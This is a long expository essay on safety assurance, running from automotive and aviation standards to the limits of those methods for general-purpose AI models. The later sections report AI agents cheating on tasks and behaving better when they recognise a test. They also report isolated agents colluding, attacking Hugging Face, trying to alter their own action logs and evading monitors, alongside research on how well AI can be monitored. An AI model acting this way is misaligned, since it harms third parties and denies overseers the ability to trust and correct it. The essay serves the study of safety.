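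These rules would have made the Nimrod's open hazards harder to hide, because nobody could have called the safety case complete while H73 was still open. They would not have stopped the project team from accepting H73 as a tolerable risk, or made QinetiQ read the reports. They also do not provide the evidence Leveson demanded. Researchers could start gathering it by giving the same system to two teams, one writing an ordinary safety case and the other using Assurance 2.0, and comparing the hazards each team misses.

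## From car standards to machine learning with a fixed task

The committee that adapted IEC 61508 for cars could assume every vehicle had a driver, who can often correct a fault before it hurts anyone. Its standard, ISO 26262, appeared in 2011 for passenger cars, and the 2018 edition extended it to trucks, buses and motorcycles. Engineers who want to remove the driver, or have a trained model handle some of the driver's visual tasks, have to work out how much of the standard depended on the driver.

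### Grading a hazard by what the driver can do

Under IEC 61508, engineers begin with how often the equipment would cause harm without protection. That is hard to estimate for steering and brakes, which are part of how a car drives and have no separate protective system beside them. Engineers using ISO 26262 instead imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and grade it in three ways:

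- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, for situations that drivers hardly ever meet, to E4, for those that take up more than 10 per cent of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 per cent could.

The three grades together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. The standard uses a table for this, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7.

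A lane-keeping system that wrongly steers a car towards oncoming traffic could cause a fatal head-on collision (S3), and people spend much of their driving time on roads where this could happen (E4). If the steering motor is weak, nearly every driver can hold the wheel straight (C1), but a car with no driver has nobody to correct the steering (C3).

With a driver: 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, level B

Without a driver: 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, level D

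Adding these grades is easier to defend than multiplying FMEA scores, because a step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a tenfold change, so adding the grades has the same effect as multiplying the underlying quantities.

Removing the driver is a bigger change than the move from level B to level D suggests. At C1, at most about one malfunction in 100 ends in harm, but with no driver nearly all of them might. Malfunctions would then have to become about 100 times rarer to keep crashes at the same level. The standard's usual target for random hardware failures is only ten times stricter at level D (10⁻⁸ per hour) than at level B (10⁻⁷ per hour). The rest of the reduction has to come from stricter development methods, whose effect on failure rates is as uncertain here as it was for SILs.

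The car industry's standard grades controllability, which is how likely a driver is to prevent harm when a system fails. The grade makes explicit one of the conditions the standard relies on, a driver who can intervene. Few industries whose standards are borrowed do this. Anyone who removes the driver has to change the grade. The grade is still a judgement and can be wrong, as Boeing was about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

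### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In May 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot system drove into the side of a truck trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US road safety regulator investigated and found no defect. The car's automatic braking had worked as built, since it was not designed to respond reliably to vehicles crossing its path.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", for products that can be dangerous even when they work as intended. Engineers look for equipment that is not good enough, such as a camera that low sun can blind, and for gaps in the specification. They then look for the triggering conditions that would turn these weaknesses into accidents. They also use simulation and long test drives to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of.

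Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, work through an example with a gap in the specification. A self-driving car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The designers never specified that a hidden area might contain a person, so the car keeps to its normal speed. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

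vt + v²/2a

to stop. Suppose the car reacts in half a second, brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead. At 30 km/h the car stops in about 9 metres. At 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres, and it would hit the pedestrian at roughly 44 km/h even if it recognised them at first sight. A better detector would not help. The designers have to specify hidden areas and make the car slow down beside them.

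Nobody can list everything that might happen on every road, so manufacturers limit where the system may drive. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. Nolte and colleagues use the example of straight city streets with one lane each way, parking lanes, pedestrians and stationary vehicles. A real operational design domain would also cover speed, weather and light. It gives the hazard analysis team a manageable set of conditions to study and serves the same purpose as the context in a safety case.

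A stated domain protects people only if something keeps the car inside it. Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways without crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere, as the driver in Florida did. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2017 that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A car that starts its journey inside the domain can still leave it if fog comes down, so it has to detect the fog and have somewhere safe to stop.

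UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is for vehicles with no human driver to take over. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and contains long lists of things a company must consider when writing the case, many of them easy to forget. The lists help with the weak point of the infusion pump's safety case, the word "only", though they can't guarantee that a list of hazards is complete. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for how well the vehicle drives, so each company must argue for its own.

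The company must also attach measurements to the claims in its safety case and keep taking them once the vehicles are on the road. If it claims that the car rarely brakes late for pedestrians in rain, it counts how often the car does. Too many instances disprove the claim, and the company has to revise the case even if nobody has been hurt. The Nimrod team had no such measurements to test its belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

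### Taking a pedestrian detector through AMLAS

Engineers still need a way to argue that one learned component is good enough for its role in the car. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building that part of the safety case. A group at the University of York first published it in 2021, and *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) presented it in a reliability engineering journal. Each of the six stages in AMLAS produces evidence and a piece of the argument.

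| Stage | What the engineers do for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | Take a hazard from the analysis of the whole car, such as hitting someone on a crossing, and state what the detector must do about it |
| Requirements | Turn this into properties they can test, such as how many people the model may miss, and in what light, weather and postures it must find them |
| Data | Collect and label pictures that match the operational design domain, and set some aside |
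| Learning | Train and compare models, and record why they chose one |
| Verification | Have a separate team test that model on pictures its developers have never used |
| Deployment | Install it with the car's own camera and computer, test the whole car, and watch for conditions the requirements did not cover |

The second stage is harder than it looks. Suppose the detector must report anyone on a crossing by the time the car is 50 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car has about two seconds before it reaches the last point at which it can stop, and a camera taking ten pictures a second gives the model 20 chances. If the model misses people in 5 per cent of pictures, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses someone every time is

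0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

Treating a model's errors in successive pictures as independent repeats the mistake engineers made about the generators at Fukushima. A model that misses a person in a dark coat in one picture will probably miss them in the next, because the coat and the light have hardly changed. The requirement therefore has to limit how many people the model misses altogether, and a score calculated picture by picture doesn't measure that. Nolte and colleagues cite other safety researchers who see an urgent need for work connecting a model's scores to the safety of the whole vehicle.

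At the verification stage, the 3/n rule sets the size of the test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, the team needs to test it on about 3,000 different pedestrians with no misses. A company can afford a test of that size. But if one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, the test contains only six wheelchair users, and a detector that missed 39 per cent of wheelchair users would still find all six about one time in 20. The team therefore has to collect many more pictures of wheelchair users than it would get from an ordinary street. It can do this only for groups it has thought of, and it may not have thought of people in carnival costumes.

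All six stages are possible because the task is fixed. A person either is or isn't on the crossing, so people can label the pictures, count the mistakes, and notice when road conditions no longer match the data. AMLAS starts from a hazard analysis that someone else has done, and it leaves others to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

### A guard for a battery estimator

Tests of this size are far too small to demonstrate the failure rates at level D, so engineers often add a guard, a simpler component that checks or blocks what the model does. ISO 26262 lets them split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent components. The guard can carry the full level D requirement, and the model then needs only ordinary quality management.

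*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies this arrangement to a model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The paper assigns the trained model to ISO/PAS 8800 and everything else, including the guard, to ISO 26262. It leaves out ISO 21448 because the estimator uses no complex sensors such as cameras or radar.

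The model estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. The guard reads voltage and temperature, and blocks the estimate if it could lead to dangerous overheating. Skoglund and colleagues stress that the guard must be able to intervene in every type of model failure. Otherwise, safety still depends partly on the model, and engineers have to assure the model's part too.

They then tested how the model responds to faulty inputs. The software stores each reading as 64 bits. The researchers held one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole battery discharge and compared the estimates with those from clean data. They repeated this for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs.

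Some faults made the estimates badly wrong. Voltage faults had the largest effect, followed by current and then temperature faults. When bits stuck at 0, the temperature readings were the most distorted of the three but still affected the estimates least. The model evidently gives temperature less weight, which nobody could have known from the inputs alone. The effect of a fault also depended on how full the battery was. One voltage fault had no effect until the charge fell below about 44 per cent.

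The study is a useful example of how to divide the work between the standards, but weaker evidence that the result is safe. The researchers left testing the guard for later. They used data from a battery discharging at room temperature, although the danger they describe arises during charging. The guard might also miss the faults they injected. The software scales every reading to lie between 0 and 1, and a single stuck bit can turn a voltage of 0.8 into 0.05, which is still inside the range and looks like a nearly empty battery. If the guard reads the same faulty signal as the model, both will be wrong at the same time, so the guard needs its own sensor to avoid this common-cause failure.

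A pedestrian detector is much harder to guard than a battery, which the car can stop charging. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs machine learning too, to detect other road users. A simpler guard could brake for any solid object its radar picked up, but it would also brake for road signs and bridges, and another vehicle might hit the car from behind.

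Stopping is not always a safe state either. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California, partly because of how it dealt with the authorities afterwards.

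### The standards in late 2026

Committees are turning these methods into standards, and they have got further for cars than for aircraft. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. For industry in general, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for all three. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes the first part of TS 22440 as a companion to existing functional safety standards.

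In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting regulations. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing detailed guidance for developers, numbered ARP6983/ED-324.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Kinds of learning left out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Learning that continues on the road may need "other requirements" |
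| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | None by name, but it has no adequate methods for its class III |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation, with comments on a draft of part 3 closed in April 2026 | None by name |
| EASA's proposed regulations | Proposed in November 2025, with comments closed in March 2026 | Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Everything except supervised learning that ends before the system enters service |

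The aviation documents favour supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Engineers can then count the model's mistakes, and if learning stops before the system enters service, the aircraft flies with the same model they tested. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, often with no single right answer to check its choices against. A model that keeps learning in service soon differs from the one the regulator approved.

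The general documents have a wider scope. According to BSI, a proposal that builds on TR 5469 applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with particular detail on machine learning. Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples of application. Engineers still do not know what to do with every kind of AI in that scope, as class III shows.

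EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that cooperates with them and may act under their oversight (level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (level 3). Its proposed regulations cover the first two levels. They also cover unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace, a trade site, reported that the agency would later add the techniques they leave out. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a concept paper exploring reinforcement learning and level 3. In September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency had not yet answered the comments on its proposal or issued a second one applying the general rules to particular fields of aviation.

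ARP6983/ED-324 also limits how dangerous a function's failure may be. Aircraft engineers grade functions from E to A, where a failure at level A could destroy the aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, states that developers cannot use the standard above level C. Failures at level C reduce safety margins or may injure people, and regulators generally want them to happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support a claim to meet that limit, compared with three billion hours at level A. The committee has kept machine learning away from functions that could cause catastrophic failure, so it avoids having to prove that such failures are very rare.

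Agreeing even on this much has been slow. The committee was formed in 2019, and its first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. At that time it hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of the end of December for publication and mid-2027 for a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

Makers of driverless cars can't adopt aviation's limit on machine learning, because recognising pedestrians is one of the car's most safety-critical tasks and no conventional program does it well enough.

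### The AI or the open road

Engineers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from machine learning. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the traditional sequence in which engineers write requirements, design each part to meet them, and then test each part against them. Nobody writes down what each number inside a trained model is for, so engineers can't trace those numbers back to requirements.

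Nolte and colleagues, who work at a German university and at companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, argue that developers can't foresee every situation a car will meet on the open road, whatever kind of software it runs. They accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as whether the training data cover enough cases, why a model gives a particular answer, and why a tiny change in a picture can alter that answer. But they think standards and researchers separate AI from other software too sharply. They recommend analysing how the car should behave before considering how to build it, and deriving the data requirements from that analysis.

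The hidden pedestrian supports them, because a car at 50 km/h would hit the pedestrian even with a perfect detector. The battery estimator is evidence against them. It has three inputs and no open road, yet the researchers could not have predicted its response to a faulty temperature reading. Opacity and the open road are therefore separate difficulties, and a driverless car has both. This matters in practice because a battery maker who dislikes the opacity can go back to measuring the charge that flows in and out. A maker of driverless cars has no such alternative for detecting pedestrians, and even a transparent detector would leave it with the difficulties of the open road.

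Bloomfield and Rushby focus more on the model. They argue that engineers can trust a critical component to fail less than once in a billion demands only if they understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They consider this infeasible for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on examples and whose inner workings are opaque.

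They also show how much it helps to understand a system's design. On its own, a run of n hours without a failure gives only an even chance of another n. If engineers have examined the design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, the same run makes another 10n hours likely. A company could then test for 10,000 hours, put a small fleet into service for its first 100,000 hours, and use that record to justify the next step.

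Cars badly need that advantage. A little over 10 people die on American roads per billion miles driven. A company would need to drive about three billion miles without a death to show, by driving alone, that its self-driving car causes fewer than one death per billion miles. Even that rate may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there cause about ten times as many.

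They propose trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with guards, the simplest of which engineers can build and assure by conventional methods. A guard that needs machine learning to see gets a simpler or different guard of its own. The alternative is to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training and testing, and they accept that a driverless car needs some of both. Two detectors trained on similar pictures may well miss the same pedestrian, much as Knight and Leveson's programs failed together. A guard that uses radar or laser ranging instead of a camera is less likely to share the mistake, but engineers would have to measure how often the two fail together before they could make strong claims about the pair's safety.

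## Which assumptions fail for general-purpose models

The makers of a pedestrian detector know what it will be used for, but people use the same general-purpose model to draft contracts, write software and ask about symptoms. They also use it as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps by running programs, visiting websites and using other tools. Safety methods from cars and aircraft therefore depend on some conditions that narrow AI still met but general-purpose models do not.

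### The eight steps of critical-systems engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps. The table lists each step and how a general-purpose model affects it.

| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and trained pilots | Anyone, anywhere, often with software the developer has never seen |
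| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range | Help with almost any task |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | From a wrong dose to help with a weapon, depending on the use |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Different for each use |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | Includes hazards that the safeguards create | Hard to finish while the list of hazards is open |
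| 6. Specify how the system works | Design documents | Nobody chose the learned numbers |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Code reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests |
| 8. Write the assurance case | Combines the other seven | Inherits their gaps |

Steps 6 and 7 are hard for any machine learning system, because nobody knows in detail how a trained model works. A general-purpose model makes steps 1 to 5 hard as well, because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications on the model have to carry out those five steps.

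Not knowing how a model will be used may be the worse problem. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although engineers verify aircraft software with fairly elementary methods. They trace the failures to step 5, and sometimes from there to earlier steps. Boeing's requirements for MCAS, for example, did not account for a single faulty sensor. Even with trained operators and a familiar product, engineers have made mistakes in the part of the work that general-purpose models make harder. Verification still matters for AI, because AI developers, unlike aircraft engineers, can't do it well. But even with a perfect method for seeing inside a model, its developer would still not know who was going to use it.

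Bloomfield and Rushby find the same gap in "guaranteed safe AI", a research proposal that would check an AI model's behaviour mathematically against a formal specification and a model of the world. By their count, it covers steps 1, 4 and 7 but leaves out hazard analysis, requirements checking and the assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps.

Methods for assuring narrow AI rest on six premises, and general-purpose models put all six under strain, some much more than others.

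### A use stated in advance

Engineers assuring the safety of a narrow system begin by writing down what it is for and where it is meant to operate. Tesla did this for Autopilot, but drivers switched it on elsewhere. The developer of a general-purpose model can't even write such a statement, because customers buy the model for uses that nobody has listed.

Khlaaf proposes writing an operational design domain for each application instead. She compares this with aviation, where a regulator approves each aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task before evaluating it for one.

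Her version describes an application under five headings: the field of use, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. A team then looks for hazards by combining entries from different headings. For example, by combining health care, training data and race, a team might find that a skin-cancer classifier could miss cancers on darker skin if too few of its training images show darker skin.

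The work is manageable for one application. Counting only the main entries, Khlaaf's sample lists name 8 kinds of people, 6 parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset:

8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations

A team that spent a minute on each would need about 106 hours, slightly more than a typical hospital FMEA takes. But Khlaaf lists 17 fields of use, each with many possible applications, so no developer could do this analysis for all of them.

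The proposal suits a company that sells a tool for summarising hospital notes, because the company knows its users and can block other requests. It does much less for a public chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is using it for medicine, whether or not anyone has assessed that use. The developer can exclude medical advice in its terms, but this protects people only if something enforces it. A chatbot that refused every medical question would also fail people who have no doctor to ask.

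### Hazards listed beforehand

Canning companies could identify their main hazard, botulism, before they decided how long to heat the food. Developers who list a general-purpose model's hazards before training it are partly guessing what it will be able to do. Lee and colleagues point out that people discover what these models can do after training, and that some weaknesses appear only in tests that resemble real use. One is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read.

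Bloomfield and Rushby suggest considering for AI a method that nuclear engineers use to handle long lists of possible events. The engineers define a "design basis", the worst events that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. If a sea wall can hold back that wave, they don't need to list the smaller ones.

Designing for the worst case works for waves because they differ mainly in height. The harms from a model differ in kind. A safeguard that stops it from helping with a biological weapon does not protect a patient from a wrong dose. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it may be difficult to find a set of worst cases that covers enough. They add that the safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul seem to rely on worst cases without explaining how they were chosen.

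Engineers can also choose the wrong worst case. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit was about 14 metres high.

Analyzing only worst cases misses harms that are small individually but large in total. Suppose a billion people each ask a model one question a day, and one answer in a million leads to an injury. That would injure 1,000 people a day, though no single case would count as a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to apply all eight steps to some representative everyday uses as well as the extreme ones. Covering both is better than covering either alone, but it still misses uses and disasters that nobody has thought of.

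### Tests that represent use

A general-purpose model may respond differently if the situation looks like a test, much as surgical staff may have taken more care because researchers were counting complications. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, responds to a picture the same way whether it comes from a test set or the road.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it follows its developers' intentions.

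Suspicion this common could remove most of the value of a test. Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 3,000 tests. By the 3/n rule, this supports a claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But if the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of them, and its behaviour when suspicious was no evidence of its behaviour otherwise, only 120 tests would count, and the claim would weaken to less than one failure in 40.

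That is the worst case. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does, or if the model is just as suspicious in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of a test but little about how this changed its behaviour. Anthropic's analysts had examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. They found signs that this awareness had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of tests, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. These figures don't show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous.

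In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. A test this obvious would understate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

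OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description of what the test measured shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

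These results can be reconciled because the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour stated both that the model was being tested and what the test measured. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning it would otherwise obey, while one that correctly identifies the test may behave more safely than usual. Developers therefore can't correct for this by assuming that every result overstates the model's safety.

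Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy, but the closer a test of dangerous behaviour comes to reality, the more harm a failure can do. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which companies use agents, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could tell such simulations from real use. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a few used it against real people.

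Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, worries that a model that can deceive people and recognise tests could look harmless until its release. It wants outside testers to have access to models' internal activity, which may show that a model has identified a situation as a possible test even if its output never mentions this.

The best reply is to measure the gap between how models behave in tests and in use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Agents meet ordinary warnings and restrictions every day, so there is plenty of real behaviour to compare with the tests. This comparison isn't possible for situations that have not yet arisen, such as an opportunity to seize control of a power grid. Partly for this reason, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before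 release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling.

### A design that stays the same

Learning from use helps most when each new product resembles the last. Downer explains the reliability of airliners this way. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may behave differently even if it shares much of the old one's design, because its behaviour comes from training.

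A company that builds on somebody else's model has even less control. Lee and colleagues note that the developer may update the model without the company's agreement, so the company is no longer running the system it assured. The developer can keep older versions available, but that solves the problem only until it withdraws them.

AI developers gain experience far faster than aircraft makers. More than a billion people use AI. If a billion people each used one model once a day, the model would be used 90 billion times in 90 days. If no catastrophe occurred in that time, the 3/n rule would support a claim of less than one catastrophe in 30 billion uses, a rate that sounds better than any in aviation.

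At a billion uses a day, however, one catastrophe in 30 billion uses means one every 30 days. Three months without a disaster can't rule out a disaster a month. More users provide more evidence about each use, but they also provide more occasions for something to go wrong, and the two effects cancel out. After t years without a catastrophe, the highest yearly rate that the record can't rule out is about

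3/t

however many people use the model. A record that supported a claim of less than one catastrophe a century would take 300 years to collect, and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

Gaining experience quickly still helps with common harms. If one answer in a million is dangerous, a developer can find examples within a day, as long as somebody notices them. A crash is hard to miss, but a person who follows bad financial advice may never learn that it was bad. Experience with one kind of use also may not apply to another. A billion conversations are weak evidence about the safety of agents that run programs overnight, just as the Nimrod's early years were no evidence about the safety of its refuelling equipment.

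Lessons from a near miss can stay useful after the model involved is replaced. UK AISI reported the incident in its cyber tests in August 2026 and paused the riskiest of those tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, reconsidered how it designs tests, and resumed most of its testing. These changes concern the environment where models run, so they will still be useful when every model in the incident is obsolete. An industry whose product keeps changing can learn more from experience if it keeps that environment stable.

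### Safeguards that fail separately

Engineers who add a second safeguard often multiply the two chances of failure as if the failures were independent, which was the mistake with Fukushima's generators. AI developers are tempted to do the same when they put an agent in a closed environment, have another model monitor it and log its actions.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Many of the agents had received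 tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, each with a one in 100 chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined. But copies of a model share tendencies from training, much as Knight and Leveson's programs shared mistakes. These agents could also pass ideas and requests to each other, so one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds.

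Other safeguards failed in the same period. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, which any later investigation would depend on, and had some small successes. This does not prove that isolation, monitoring and records all failed for one reason. OpenAI was also running the test without the same safeguards it uses for its public products, so the incident is weaker evidence about those products. But anyone who had estimated the chance of all three failing by multiplying their separate probabilities would have badly underestimated it.

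An agent can also search for gaps, which a flood can't. Suppose two safeguards each let through one attempt in 100, independently, so that both fail one time in 10,000. If 700 agents make 15 different attempts each, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,500 = 65 per cent

Independence would not be enough here even if the developer had it. The safeguards would also have to stop the search early.

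The usual reply is to combine safeguards of different kinds, such as a network block that involves no AI, a monitor based on another company's model, and a person with authority to intervene. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that this diversity makes systems more reliable, but warn that it is very difficult to show by how much. A developer could get some evidence by staging attacks on all the safeguards together and counting how often they fail at the same time.

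Monitoring is a weak source of independent protection because companies typically use one advanced model to watch another, and the two may have the same blind spots. It may also be getting less effective. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) refers in general terms to researchers who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

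### A person who can take over

The car industry's controllability grade assumes that the driver notices a failure and has something safe to do about it.

Nobody at OpenAI was in that position during the break-in. By Forlini's account, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

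People could have read all the messages, but only if they had known that the messages existed among the activity of tens of thousands of agents. The agents sent about 14,000 messages a day, which five people working eight-hour shifts could have read at 10 seconds each. Even afterwards, the METR investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

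AI companies sometimes promise a "human in the loop", but Khlaaf objects that they seldom explain what the person is there to do. She lists nine possible roles from a study by three legal scholars. The person might be there to step in during an emergency, slow the system down or take responsibility when it goes wrong. Someone whose job is to take responsibility may have neither the time nor the controls to step in.

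Most users of general-purpose models have no training. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that guidance on human factors usually concerns trained operators. A pilot knows what a normal flight looks like, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash can't easily recognise a wrong answer that sounds right.

Stopping a model is much easier and safer than stopping an airliner in flight, because a developer can cut off access to a model on its own computers. UK AISI could pause its riskiest tests for weeks because no hospital or airport depended on them. During development and testing, the assumption that a system can be stopped safely can therefore hold better than it does for a driverless car, if the monitoring is fast enough for somebody to act on it.

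The assumption that switching a system off makes it safe becomes less reliable as people come to depend on a general-purpose model. A hospital that had replaced its night staff with AI agents could not safely switch them off overnight. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. And stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as deleting a database.

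A company can require a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible. This is like a crew's authority to call off a landing, and it works while requests are rare enough for someone to think about each one. A person who receives 400 requests a day will probably start approving them as carelessly as some surgical teams tick boxes on a checklist.

### Assuring the use instead of the model

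Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", which would mean giving up on assuring general-purpose models themselves. They consider it intractable to make an opaque model reliably share human aims, so they want engineers to assure the system around the model, including its guards, as with driverless cars. Safety would then not depend on the model behaving well. Aviation already works this way, since the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and examines software only as part of a particular aircraft.

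Suppose a delivery company uses a general-purpose model to plan its routes. The model may produce a plan that sends a heavy lorry over a weak bridge or keeps a driver at the wheel for 14 hours. An ordinary program can check every plan against the bridge limits and legal hours, and reject any that break them. The company knows what the model is used for, can list the hazards and can verify the checker with conventional methods. The checker still works if the developer replaces the model. It therefore restores most of the six premises, even if no one understands the model.

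The approach works best where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Such tasks include making timetables, writing mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check, and choosing drug doses when the safe range is known. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers can test a model on some other tasks by running it several times with slightly different inputs. For example, an employer could check a recruitment tool for bias by changing only the applicant's name and seeing whether the decision changes.

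When nobody can specify what a correct answer looks like, the checker probably needs AI too, and may share the model's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, and they place general agents among the hardest cases. An agent that handles somebody's correspondence might send many kinds of message, and whether one of them is harmful can depend on a conversation from last year. A guard can still limit how many messages the agent sends, who receives them, and which files the agent can access. These restrictions limit the damage, but they don't show that any particular message is safe.

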